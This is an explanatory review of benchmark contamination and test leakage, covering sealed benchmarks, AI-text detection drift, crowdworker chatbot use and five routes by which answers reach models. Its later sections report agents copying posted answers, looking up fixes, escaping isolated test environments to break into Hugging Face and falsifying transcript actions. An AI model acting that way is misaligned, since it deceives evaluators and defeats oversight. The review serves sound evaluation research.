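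### Benchmarks that resist contamination by design

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* proposes publishing test questions in a form that a model can answer but can't learn from. In a Transformer, the design behind most language models, every layer computes two lists of numbers for each token, called a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. With these stored, the model can answer without the original words, but ordinary training needs the words because the model learns by predicting each one from those before it. The benchmark's makers would therefore publish the stored keys and values, one further list of numbers for the last token, and the correct answer in plain text.

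The proposal sets three requirements. Recovering the question from the numbers must be impractical, a model must answer about as well from the numbers as from the text, and the numbers must be translatable from one model to another, since each model has its own internal code. The paper cites evidence that simple mathematical mappings can connect the internals of different models, but it doesn't test a complete benchmark in this form. The method doesn't suit long conversations or tasks in which an agent's actions change what it sees next.

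File size seems manageable. The keys and values for 100,000 tokens of Llama 2 take up 50 gigabytes, but the paper cites a compression method that keeps 0.7% of them, or 350 megabytes, with a small effect on performance.

Keeping the questions secret is harder. The paper acknowledges attacks that reconstruct text from stored keys and values, and says they work much less well on newer model designs. A simpler attack is to instruct the model to repeat the question, which it can probably do if it can answer the question from the stored keys and values. A developer could also leave the keys and values fixed and train the model to produce the published answers from them. The format would keep questions out of an ordinary web crawl, much as encryption does, but it probably wouldn't stop a developer who wanted to cheat.

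### Checking a secret test for errors

Users of a public benchmark can find wrong answers and ambiguous questions. If a benchmark is secret, a mistake in it may distort scores for years. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* also objects that private testing makes independent verification harder and disadvantages developers of open models, who can less easily afford it.

Partial release answers some of this objection. Rajore and colleagues suggest that the owner commit to each item separately. An auditor then picks 100 items at random, and the owner reveals them, unable to substitute better ones because of the earlier commitments. If fewer than 95% of the items were sound, the chance that all 100 would be sound is below 0.6% (0.95^100). However, a test of 1,000 items could still contain a few dozen bad ones, and the 100 revealed items can no longer serve as secret questions.

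The owner can let outside experts read every item under a confidentiality agreement to find the remaining errors. Each reviewer could leak the questions, so the access log has to include them. Rajore and colleagues also describe running a checking program on the sealed items and releasing only the result. That could find duplicates and missing answers without exposing the items, but a chemist would still have to check whether the chemistry questions are well worded.

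If the owner saves each model's answers and later publishes them with the retired questions, anyone can check for faulty questions, remove them and recalculate the scores. The corrections may come too late for people who have already chosen a model based on the old scores. To shorten the delay, the owner could replace a fifth of the questions each year and publish the retired ones. Outsiders would then see every question within five years, and the four-fifths kept each year would still allow comparisons from one year to the next.

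## Whether old text still serves or new writing must be collected

An evaluator who wants to seal fresh essays has to find people to write them, and she can't assume they will write without a chatbot. Text from before 2022 is much cheaper, but people disagree about whether it is good enough.

Defenders of old text argue that a new essay is only as trustworthy as the conditions it was written under, so it can't provide evidence as strong as a sound archive date. Critics reply that developers have probably already trained on most old public text. They add that old text covers no recent subjects, that archives kept an unrepresentative part of it, and that people now use the language differently.

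### What archives kept

A web crawler finds pages by following links, so it captures popular sites often and may never reach a page that nobody links to. Some site owners block crawlers, and crawlers can't read private messages, most workplace documents or posts behind a login. An old web corpus therefore contains plenty of news, reference pages and marketing, but little of what people write to each other. Library collections contain an even higher proportion of edited prose.

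Old text also reflects the topics of its time. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* tracked words in podcasts and found that "pandemic", "vaccine" and "mask" surged in 2020 and 2021 and then declined. "Prompt" has become more common since 2022, as people talk about using chatbots. An editor who takes all her text from 2021, the last full year before ChatGPT, gets far too much about the pandemic and nothing that discusses chatbots as people do now.

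### Changes in human language since 2022

Changes in style are harder to measure than changes in subject, because a recent article full of chatbot vocabulary may have been written by a chatbot. Some linguists therefore study unscripted speech, because speakers cannot paste generated text into it.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts, about half from before 2022 and half from after. Of 34 words associated with chatbots, 20 appeared in the recordings. Fourteen of these became more common and six less common, with a weighted average rise of about 23%. Use of their synonyms rose by about 3%, which chance could explain. Use of "surpass" more than doubled, but use of "crucial" fell by a quarter. The researchers leave open whether chatbots caused the change.

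The larger podcast study used 824,634 episodes that a classifier had judged to be spontaneous. The researchers predicted how often people would have used a word without ChatGPT by combining other words whose use had followed the same course before the chatbot's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than predicted 13 to 18 months after the release (interval 22% to 63%). It later fell to 15% below the prediction, after the press and social media had made it notorious as a sign of AI. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their predicted levels.

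The same researchers tested whether people pick up words directly from chatbots. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used a particular synonym, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%, and only 15 players noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The experiment lasted a single session, so it can't show whether the habit persists.

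Writing seems to have changed more than speech. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (2024) compared abstracts and talks by the same machine-learning researchers and found that language models had a smaller effect on the talks. This would make sense if most of the change in abstracts came from generated text and only some from new habits. The paper warns that readers may soon suspect a paper was generated when its authors wrote it themselves but picked up the style from reading so much generated prose.

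Studies of student writing show the same mixture. In *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025), essays from a free online course became longer after ChatGPT's release, with less varied vocabulary and more words typical of chatbots. The researchers could not confirm that students had used a model. In *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026), Colando, Franke and colleagues studied 1,619 reports from one university course that had offered the same choice of assignments since 2021. "Enhance" appeared 14 times in the 691 reports from 2021 and 2022, and 122 times in the 758 from 2024 and 2025. "Underscore" went from no uses to 35.

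Colando and colleagues think students were mostly consulting chatbots, though some may have been imitating prose they had read. The pattern within the reports supports the chatbot explanation. The style changed most in the introductions and conclusions, which students might be most tempted to hand over to a model, and least in the methods sections. If the students' own style had changed, the difference should be more evenly spread, although introductions leave more room for style. Colando and colleagues also describe a study of 4,820 psychology reports in which eight chatbot words rose sharply between 2023 and 2024 and then fell in 2025. The fall doesn't show that students had gone back to writing unaided, because they may have been deleting the words to hide their use of AI.

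### What a high flag rate means

If a detector flags more essays from 2026 than from 2019, students may be submitting more generated text, their own style may have changed, or both. Ordinary language change can cause a large increase by itself. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) trained detectors as if only text up to 2010 were certain to be human, then ran them on scientific abstracts written up to 2020, almost all of which were also human. A widely used word-frequency method estimated that 2.3% of sentences were generated in 2010 and 15.1% in 2020. A trained classifier's false positive rate rose from 14% to 27% of sentences.

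A change in human style, such as more polished prose, can also raise or lower the flag rate, depending on the detector. *Style as a Confound* ran 13 detectors on manuscripts by non-native English speakers before and after professional editing. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered MAGE's from 17% to 8%. Binoculars flagged almost nothing in either version.

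Ren and colleagues partly solved the problem with an adaptive detector, which learns from the texts it has to classify. They trained it on known generated text plus an unlabelled mixture of human and generated text from the year being tested. Its false positive rate stayed near 10% from 2010 to 2020, but it was worse at catching generated text. When they trained detectors on text from 2020 and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025, the ordinary classifiers gave an estimate of the rise in AI use more than three times the adaptive detector's. The commercial detector Pangram gave an estimate close to the adaptive detector's, so the drift in human style may not yet matter much for a large, regularly updated detector.

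The best way to separate chatbot use from changes in people's own writing is to compare supervised and unsupervised writing from both periods. Suppose a detector catches 80% of generated essays and flags 2% of a school's homework essays from 2019 and 20% of those from 2026. The usual correction estimates that (20 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2), or 23%, of the 2026 homework essays were generated. But the detector also flags 4% of the school's handwritten exam essays from 2019 and 14% of those from 2026. If nobody could use a chatbot in the exam room, the extra ten points must come from changes in the students' own writing. If those changes raised the false positive rate for homework by the same ten points, that rate is now 12%, and the estimated share of generated homework falls to (20 − 12) ÷ (80 − 12), or 12%.

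The school needs the 2019 exams because students write differently in exams than in homework. If it compared the 2026 exams directly with the 2019 homework, it would mistake part of that difference for a change over time.

### Adjusting an old corpus

Statisticians have several ways to make old text more like the text an evaluator cares about. The simplest is to match by genre, comparing old news with new news and old essays with new essays. Milička and colleagues matched texts even more closely by pairing human and generated continuations of the same opening. Matching removes the differences between genres, but not the changes that have occurred within a genre since the old texts were written.

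Reweighting corrects the proportions. Suppose an old corpus has 950 news articles and 50 personal letters, and the evaluator wants equal shares. Each article then gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53, and each letter gets 0.5 ÷ 0.05, or 10. The price is a less precise result:

effective number of texts = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 1,000² ÷ (950 × 0.53² + 50 × 10²), or about 190, so the thousand texts are only as informative as 190 chosen in the right proportions. If the 50 letters all came from one family, reweighting would make matters worse. Reweighting also cannot supply a kind of writing that the corpus lacks.

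An evaluator can also use several reference years to measure how quickly a detector's error rate changes. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of essays from 2012, 1.5% from 2016 and 2% from 2020, a straight line predicts about 2.8% for 2026. Using several years also keeps the pandemic from dominating the estimate. But the prediction assumes that the trend continued, and word use can change quickly once chatbots are involved, as it did when "delve" rose and fell. The detector's makers probably also trained it on human text from the last years before ChatGPT, so its error rate on those years may be unusually low.

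These adjustments work best for gradual changes that began before 2022. To check whether they are still accurate for 2026, an evaluator needs at least some text that people certainly wrote in 2026.

### Paying people to write

New writing can cover any subject, reflect current usage, and stay out of training data from the start. The evaluator can also ask for consent, keep the drafts, and choose a balanced group of writers. Ren and colleagues say they know of no way to get verified recent human text except by paying for it, and expect this to be hardest for researchers with small budgets.

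Researchers often pay people small amounts to complete surveys and other short tasks through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific. Within months of ChatGPT's release, some of these workers were using it to write. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 MTurk workers to summarise medical abstracts for their study *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for the same task before ChatGPT and on new ones from ChatGPT. It labelled 21 of the workers' 46 summaries as generated, or 15 with a stricter threshold, which gives the often-quoted range of 33% to 46%. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. But with so few summaries, the true share could have been anywhere from 20% to 61%, and summarising is a task that chatbots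 do particularly well.

The next month, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran a follow-up on Prolific to test ways of preventing crowd workers from using language models, dividing 720 workers among nine versions of the task (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023).

| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
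| Indirect request for the worker's own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use a chatbot | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

*Estimated share of summaries written with a language model. Each figure is uncertain by roughly four to seven points either way.*

A direct request combined with an obstacle cut the estimate by almost half, but about one summary in six was still generated. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used ChatGPT didn't help much, because only 11 of the 31 workers with strong evidence against them, such as pasted pieces of the ChatGPT page, admitted it. The direct request also had a drawback, since the summaries that seemed human kept fewer of the abstracts' key terms.

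The newest evidence suggests that most online research is much cleaner than this. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) persuaded 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to share their chat histories and work records. This let them see what workers had asked ChatGPT during each task, without relying on a detector. About 68% had used it on a task at least once, but only 1% of the group's 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026 were assisted. Just 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Researchers hardly ever refused to pay for assisted work, and they paid for all 60 submissions in which the worker had clearly broken a ban on AI.

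The 1% figure is probably too low for somebody commissioning essays. It covers all kinds of studies, including many in which people only click on answers, and workers used ChatGPT more on longer and better-paid tasks. Sehgal and colleagues also had no records from other chatbots, which about three-quarters of the workers used more than once a month. But choosing only regular ChatGPT users may have raised the figure. Because the use was concentrated among a few workers, a corpus builder can start with small trial tasks and drop the people whose work looks suspicious.

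How many crowdworkers use chatbots depends heavily on the platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk in the summer of 2025. They judged that 4 of 50 people on Prolific and 41 of 49 on MTurk had used a chatbot, based on copying and pasting and the workers' own admissions.

### AI agents that answer surveys

Software agents can now fill in a survey with no person involved. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built one whose answers were as coherent as a person's. According to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*, it evaded detection 99.8% of the time. His result doesn't show how many such agents are in use.

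*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) looked for AI agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The researchers flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and 1% or fewer on every other platform. Most flagged respondents behaved like the crude survey bots that long predate chatbots. People who used a chatbot to help with their answers were a separate problem, as were careless human answers, which the researchers considered the biggest problem.

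Prolific, one of the platforms tested, paid for the study and made the main detection tool it used. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that, in a trial, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by agents and none of the 124 completed by people. With so few human surveys, its false positive rate could be about 2.4%, so all the flags outside MTurk could be errors. The trial covered only five AI systems, and an agent built to evade this tool might do better. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool. The study is good evidence that ordinary agents were rare on most platforms when the researchers collected their data, but weaker evidence about well-disguised ones.

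### What each safeguard proves

| Safeguard | What it shows | What can get past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written promise | The writer knew the rule | A lie | Almost none |
| Blocked pasting | The writer didn't paste into the form, if the block worked | Retyping, or switching off the block | Lost evidence and sometimes worse answers |
| Keystroke record | When the writer typed, deleted and pasted | Retyping, or software that imitates typing | Recording software and some loss of privacy |
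| Supervised room | Who wrote the text, and that supervisors saw no outside help | A hidden phone or a memorised text | Staff, rooms and travel |
| Handwriting | Somebody wrote out the words by hand | Copying from a screen | Transcription |
| Authorship certificate | Somebody vouched for the text | Anything the issuer didn't check | Depends on the checks |

A promise not to use AI may be enough from people with little reason to cheat. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no use. But they detected only four users among 50 people who weren't asked, so the difference could be due to chance.

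Blocking the paste command on MTurk worked badly. At least 27% of the workers still seemed to use a chatbot, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. The survey recorded no keystrokes for 14% of the workers, probably because they had switched off the script that blocked pasting. Even when it works, blocking pasting removes one of the clearest signs of chatbot use.

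Recording keystrokes while still allowing pasting preserves that evidence. Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted text into every open question. One person pasted the words "Ask ChatGPT" along with an answer and then deleted them. This method misses anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer, but Xu and Malkin doubt that people would bother, since retyping saves no time. That is plausible for a two-line survey answer but not for an essay, because retyping 500 words at 40 words a minute takes under 13 minutes, and composing them takes much longer. Steady typing with hardly any revision would be suspicious, but a patient cheat could add a few false starts.

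Handwriting has the same weakness, because anyone can copy generated text by hand. Handwritten text is much stronger evidence of human authorship if it is produced in a supervised room without phones, where the writers learn the topic only when they sit down. The supervisors should also keep the rough drafts. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, lets authors register books as "Human Authored" on their own declaration. This may discourage lying, but it doesn't involve anyone observing the writing. An independent supervisor's certificate for a particular session would be better evidence.

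Collecting essays under supervision is expensive. At the $15 an hour that Xu and Malkin paid, 5,000 one-hour essays would cost $75,000 in writers' pay. With one supervisor for every 20 writers, the sessions would also take 250 hours of supervisors' time, and typing up handwritten essays would add to the cost.

Supervised writing also differs from ordinary writing. People in a supervised room have a time limit, an assigned topic, no reference books and little chance to revise. They know somebody is watching, and those willing to come may not be typical writers. Xu and Malkin saw a similar difference with their survey. Online workers often looked at other websites while taking it, but none of the 88 student volunteers who took it in person did. Longer sessions, a choice of topics and an offline dictionary would make the conditions more natural, though each makes supervision harder.

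Supervised writers may also have picked up words from chatbots, as the players of the picture game did. Their essays are still human writing and are the right standard for a detector that has to judge people's writing in 2026. But a linguist studying English as it was before chatbots influenced it can only use old text.

For most other purposes, an evaluator can combine a large old corpus with a small amount of new writing. Commissioning 300 supervised essays at $15 each would cost $4,500 in writers' pay. If a detector flags none of them, its false positive rate on essays like those is probably below 1%. If it flags 30, the rate she measured on old text no longer applies, at least to essays written under supervision.

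### Papers that nobody has scanned

Old papers that exist only in boxes are human-written and unseen by any model. They can also fill some of the gaps in web archives, because they include letters, diaries, minutes and school work. Exam scripts from the years just before ChatGPT would be especially useful, because students wrote them by hand under supervision, in nearly current English. They also provide the older sample for the comparison that separates generated text from a change in style. Many schools destroy exam scripts after a few years, so anyone who wants them should ask soon.

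Privacy is the main obstacle. The people who wrote recent letters and exam scripts, or who are discussed in the letters, are often still alive and never agreed to be studied. Removing names isn't always enough, since a letter about an illness in a small town may still identify the patient. Letter-writers or their heirs also usually hold the copyright, even when an archive owns the letters themselves. Colando and colleagues let students opt out of having their reports used in the research, and published only aggregated data from the rest for privacy and copyright reasons. An evaluator with a sealed test can keep the documents private more easily than a linguist who wants to publish a corpus, but still needs permission to use them.

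Asking for consent can bias a collection. About 12% of the reports in Colando and colleagues' course are missing because students opted out. If students who had used a chatbot opted out more often, the remaining reports would contain a smaller share of generated text than the full set. Papers from before ChatGPT don't have this problem, but opt-outs may still remove the most personal writing.

Families and archivists have also chosen what to keep. Letters survive more often from people who were prominent, well educated or settled in one place, and somebody may have thrown out the embarrassing ones. An evaluator can reduce this bias by drawing from many kinds of archive and reporting where each document came from, but can't recover what people threw away.

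If the papers are digitised with text-recognition software based on a language model, the software may change the wording, as it did in some of talkie's training texts. And if the evaluator sends the scans to a commercial service, the text is no longer sealed. She should have people transcribe the papers, or use simple recognition software on an offline computer, and check a sample of the results against the originals.

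## Whether sealed test data stay sealed

Sealed questions are useful only if an evaluator eventually gives them to a model, and every test run could leak something. Some evaluators consider secrecy enough protection. The research group Epoch AI keeps nearly all of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, private. In *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report on models' attempts at the hardest problems, it defends letting models search the web on the grounds that the problems aren't public and the rules allow models to look up papers. Angulo and colleagues, however, argue that withholding test items closes only one of five routes by which answers can reach a model.

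### Five types of leakage

Angulo and colleagues classify leakage by when information about the answer reaches the model. They further divide leakage during training by what the information is about.

In direct leakage, the training data contain the test item itself. In a recent example from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, MiMo-V2.5-Base wrote out 73.8% of HumanEval's problems with their reference answers. Paraphrases and translations of an item also count as direct leakage, because withholding the original would have prevented them.

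In derivative leakage, the training data contain the document that a test item was based on. Suppose a geneticist writes a secret question about a patient described in a published case report. A model trained on the report may remember the diagnosis even if the question has stayed secret. Tests in medicine, law and cybersecurity are especially prone to this because their writers usually need a documented case to know the right answer.

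Temporal leakage occurs when a model has learned the answer to a test question that was still open when it was written. A question written in 2023 might ask which gene causes a disease, given the evidence available at the time. If researchers identified the gene in 2025, a model with a 2026 training cutoff can recall it, even if the evaluators never shared the question.

Distributional leakage occurs when a test question is new and secret but follows a pattern so common in the training data that the model can answer it without the intended reasoning. Angulo and colleagues cite work in which models did well on newly written word problems but often failed when researchers changed the names or numbers, or added an irrelevant clause.

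In acquired leakage, the model gets the answer during the test. It may find the answer in a file left in the test environment, find it on the web, or break out of the environment to reach it. Precautions about training data don't prevent this, since the model needn't have seen the answer beforehand.

The two sides disagree partly about what a score should measure. Angulo and colleagues themselves say that earlier access to information is a problem only if it lets a model reach the score without the ability the test is meant to measure. Remembering a case report is legitimate on a test of medical knowledge, but it would make the score on a test of diagnostic reasoning misleading. Epoch AI counts looking up theorems as part of doing mathematics, so its case for relying on secrecy is fairly good. The same argument would not work for a forecasting test, or for a secret test built from public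 records.

### What evaluators report

Angulo and colleagues also examined how often published scores come with information about these five types of leakage. Two coders from outside the team read 41 documents, of which 38 were suitable: 12 system cards (developers' reports on new models), 19 benchmark papers and 7 third-party reports. In each document, the coders looked at the first capability score and recorded whether the document described any precaution against each type. No document addressed all five types.

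| Type of leakage | Precaution reported in full | Precaution at least mentioned | Coders gave the same code | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5% | 21% | 69% | 0.33 |
| Derivative | 0% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Temporal | 8% | 16% | 83% | 0.31 |
| Distributional | 8% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Acquired | 5% | 38% | 55% | 0.24 |

*From Angulo and colleagues. The reporting figures cover 38 documents, or 21 for acquired leakage, which needs a system that can reach outside its own weights. The agreement figures cover 29.*

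Kappa measures how much better two coders agree than they would by chance. With partial credit for near misses, the coders' average agreement over all eight items on their coding sheet was 0.759, and chance would have produced 0.693. So

kappa = (0.759 − 0.693) ÷ (1 − 0.693) = 0.21

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. One coder later recoded five documents without seeing the earlier codes and reached a kappa of 0.84 with their first attempt, much higher than the kappa between the two coders. Both coders almost always recorded that a document contained nothing about derivative or distributional leakage. Chance alone predicts nearly all of that agreement, so the zeros in the table don't indicate frequent disagreement.

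The disagreement about acquired leakage is more serious. In ten of the eighteen disputed cases, the coders disagreed about whether the question applied. Angulo and colleagues have since written a rule for deciding this, but nobody has tested it.

The audit measures only what evaluators write about one score per document. It would count a developer as silent if the developer took every precaution but didn't mention them, or described them only for a different benchmark. The finding that hardly anyone covers all five types is still reliable because it doesn't depend on how the coders settled borderline cases, but the exact percentages are much less certain.

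### Answers found on the web

Acquired leakage is the easiest type to observe, because an agent's search history shows which pages it opened. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search agents from Perplexity on three public benchmarks and checked whether the agents had opened copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. The agents had opened copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many subjects, about 1% of those in SimpleQA, and 2% to 4% of those in GPQA. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam restrict access to their file, but other users had posted open copies, sometimes after removing the marker string. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, then found the posted answer and submitted that instead.

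Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the affected questions, because questions with posted answers might just be easier. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the agents' overall scores on Humanity's Last Exam would change by only about half a point (3.4% of questions × 15 points). The true effect could be larger, because the check recognised only Hugging Face addresses that contained the benchmark's name. It could also differ between products, since agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never opened a Hugging Face page.

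Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaks on any website. They ran Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions and had a language model judge whether the pages the agent read gave away the answers. The agent found the answers to about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, a set drawn from Indian medical entrance exams that many websites reproduce. In the other five sets, the figure was between 1% and 8%.

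The agent usually answered correctly once it had opened a page containing the answer. On MedMCQA, it was right 19% of the time just before opening such a page and 79% of the time one step later. This somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the researchers counted a step with no answer as wrong. The effect on the total score was much smaller, since leaving out every MedMCQA question whose answer the agent had found lowers its score from 87% to about 85%.

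Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 and 20.8% on the 77 for which its searches returned no site associated with benchmarks, a difference that matches the estimate. But the agent found the answers to only three of the 149, which could have added at most two points. The rest of the difference may have arisen only because the 77 questions were harder.

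An agent can find many of a test's answers online and still score only slightly higher. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on American medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so search could have added at most three points. On a harder test, finding the answers could raise the score far more.

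CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported similar cases in late 2025 after searching its old test records. GPT-5 and its predecessor o3 had solved a few hacking puzzles by finding published solutions. Twice in 498 programming tasks, o3 looked up a newer version of the software that already contained the fix. Agents also found one puzzle's answer in a settings file that came with the test, which required no internet access. Successes like these were rare, but agents tried to solve tasks in unintended ways much more often.

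The puzzles and faults were real, and people had solved them before anyone made them into a test. Because the solutions were already public, keeping the selection of tasks secret would not have solved the problem. Secrecy protects FrontierMath better because its problems were newly written.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face. According to Angulo and colleagues, OpenAI first described the agents as seeking the test's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, concluded that the agents mostly seemed to want to understand how the scoring worked. According to both accounts, agents had already obtained answers without needing the break-in. Isolation failed whatever the agents'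 aim, but we can't tell from one incident how often that happens.

### People with access

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know an AI company was involved. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to all of them and their solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Meyer (2025) covered the reaction that January in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. In a statement quoted in the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material. OpenAI employees had publicly described the problems as "strongly held out".

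The reserved solutions allow a check on that promise. If OpenAI had trained on the solutions it could see, its models should do better on those problems than on the others. When Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the three easier tiers. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those and 42% of the other 53. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that it couldn't. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar result for the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of the others.

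The results from the hardest tier are the opposite of what leakage would produce, although the reserved problems there may just be easier. In the other tiers, the 95% interval for the ten-point gap runs from about −5 to 25 points. This is consistent with either no leakage or a large advantage, because a reserve of 53 problems is too small to distinguish them. All these scores predate June 2026, when Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems.

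Companies with no stake in a benchmark also receive its items when an evaluator tests their models on it. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, keeps its scored items private. If a company offers contract terms that forbid training on the items or storing them, *M-GATE* uses those terms. Other companies receive the items under their standard terms. An evaluator who wants to compare twenty companies' models therefore has to trust up to twenty companies with the items. If she lets the models search the web, their queries may also pass parts of the questions to a search engine.

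### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. This is the set of 500 programming tasks on which CAISI caught o3 looking up fixes, and OpenAI had published it in August 2024. In each task, a model must fix a bug that programmers had already fixed in one of 12 public software projects, and automatic tests check the result.

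To look for leakage, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task and its solution, and let it question three other models for up to 15 turns. Another model checked that GPT-5's questions didn't give too much away. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the task in some cases. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when GPT-5 gave it only the task's ID. This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks or fixes, but OpenAI doesn't say how many.

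Some of the leakage would have occurred even if OpenAI had kept the tasks secret. In one task, the tests require a setting that the instructions never mention. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had introduced this setting around version 4.1, information from the project's public release notes. This is what Angulo and colleagues call derivative leakage, because the model had learned from the material the task was based on.

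The unmentioned setting also points to a fault in the benchmark. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. Many tests rejected correct fixes because of details that the instructions left out, such as the name of a function. These flaws make the tasks extremely hard or impossible to solve honestly. A model without inside knowledge that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so further gains would increasingly have come from knowing the missing details.

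OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The same questioning revealed fewer leaks there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But OpenAI later audited the benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

### Isolation, review and replacement

Those who rely on held-out sets can reply that additional precautions close most of the other routes. The simplest precaution against acquired leakage is to disconnect the test from the internet and remove leftover files. This is harder for tasks that need a connection. CAISI left the internet on during its programming tests so that agents could install software. For search agents, Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same stored collection of documents. This makes the comparison fair, but it no longer shows how well an agent handles the open web. Blocking known benchmark sites keeps the web available,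 but Han and colleagues warn that copies also appear elsewhere and advise combining several filters.

An evaluator can also correct a score by reading the transcript, the record of what the agent did. After releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved its detection of cheating and found 11 more suspect answers on BrowseComp, a test of web research, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The model still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

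Transcript review can miss leaks, as Anthropic's first attempt did. The automatic judge Wang and colleagues used caught 83% of the leaks that people found in one set of questions. *Agent2World* (2025) reports that nothing a search agent retrieved for 50 tasks shared ten consecutive words with the correct solution. But a reworded solution would have passed this check, and with only 50 tasks, the true leak rate could still be about 6%. Outsiders often can't run this check on commercial search agents, which typically show only a summary and a list of sources.

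Evaluators also can't fully trust a transcript if the agent could alter it. Wijk and colleagues estimated that over 7% of the transcripts they studied from the July incident contained deliberately falsified actions. Angulo and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the environment's network traffic from outside, where the agent can't change the record. Such monitoring can reveal an escape only after it has happened.

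Regularly replacing the items limits direct leakage. It also limits temporal leakage if the new questions concern matters still unresolved at the model's training cutoff. It doesn't prevent derivative leakage if the new items come from public documents, or acquired leakage, since an agent can find an item the day somebody posts it. To look for distributional leakage, the evaluator can change names and numbers without changing the difficulty, then report the scores on both versions. A larger drop on the changed version than chance would explain would suggest that the model relied on a familiar pattern.

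### A record for every run

A benchmark's maker can describe how they wrote and stored the items, but can't know whether a model will find the answers when someone else runs the test later. Angulo and colleagues therefore propose attaching a short record to each published score. It has four fields: results for separate groups of items, the test set-up and number of attempts, the precautions against each type of leakage, and whether others can generate fresh items.

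For each type of leakage, the evaluator enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". The form includes "unknown" because requiring a definite answer would encourage evaluators to guess about training data they can't inspect. An evaluator who doesn't give a definite answer should say whether nobody could know it, she didn't check, or she knows but can't disclose it.

For example, an evaluator might base a genetics test on published case reports and keep the scored questions private. In the test's record, she could list direct leakage as controlled, derivative leakage as not controlled, and temporal leakage as unknown because she can't verify the model's training cutoff. If she turned off internet access and read the transcripts but didn't monitor the environment from outside, acquired leakage would also be unknown for any agent that might have been able to break out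 of it.

Angulo and colleagues haven't yet tested whether evaluators can fill in the form reliably or whether readers understand it. The entries are the evaluator's own statements. The accompanying software warns when an evaluator claims "controlled" without giving evidence, but it can't check whether the evidence is true.

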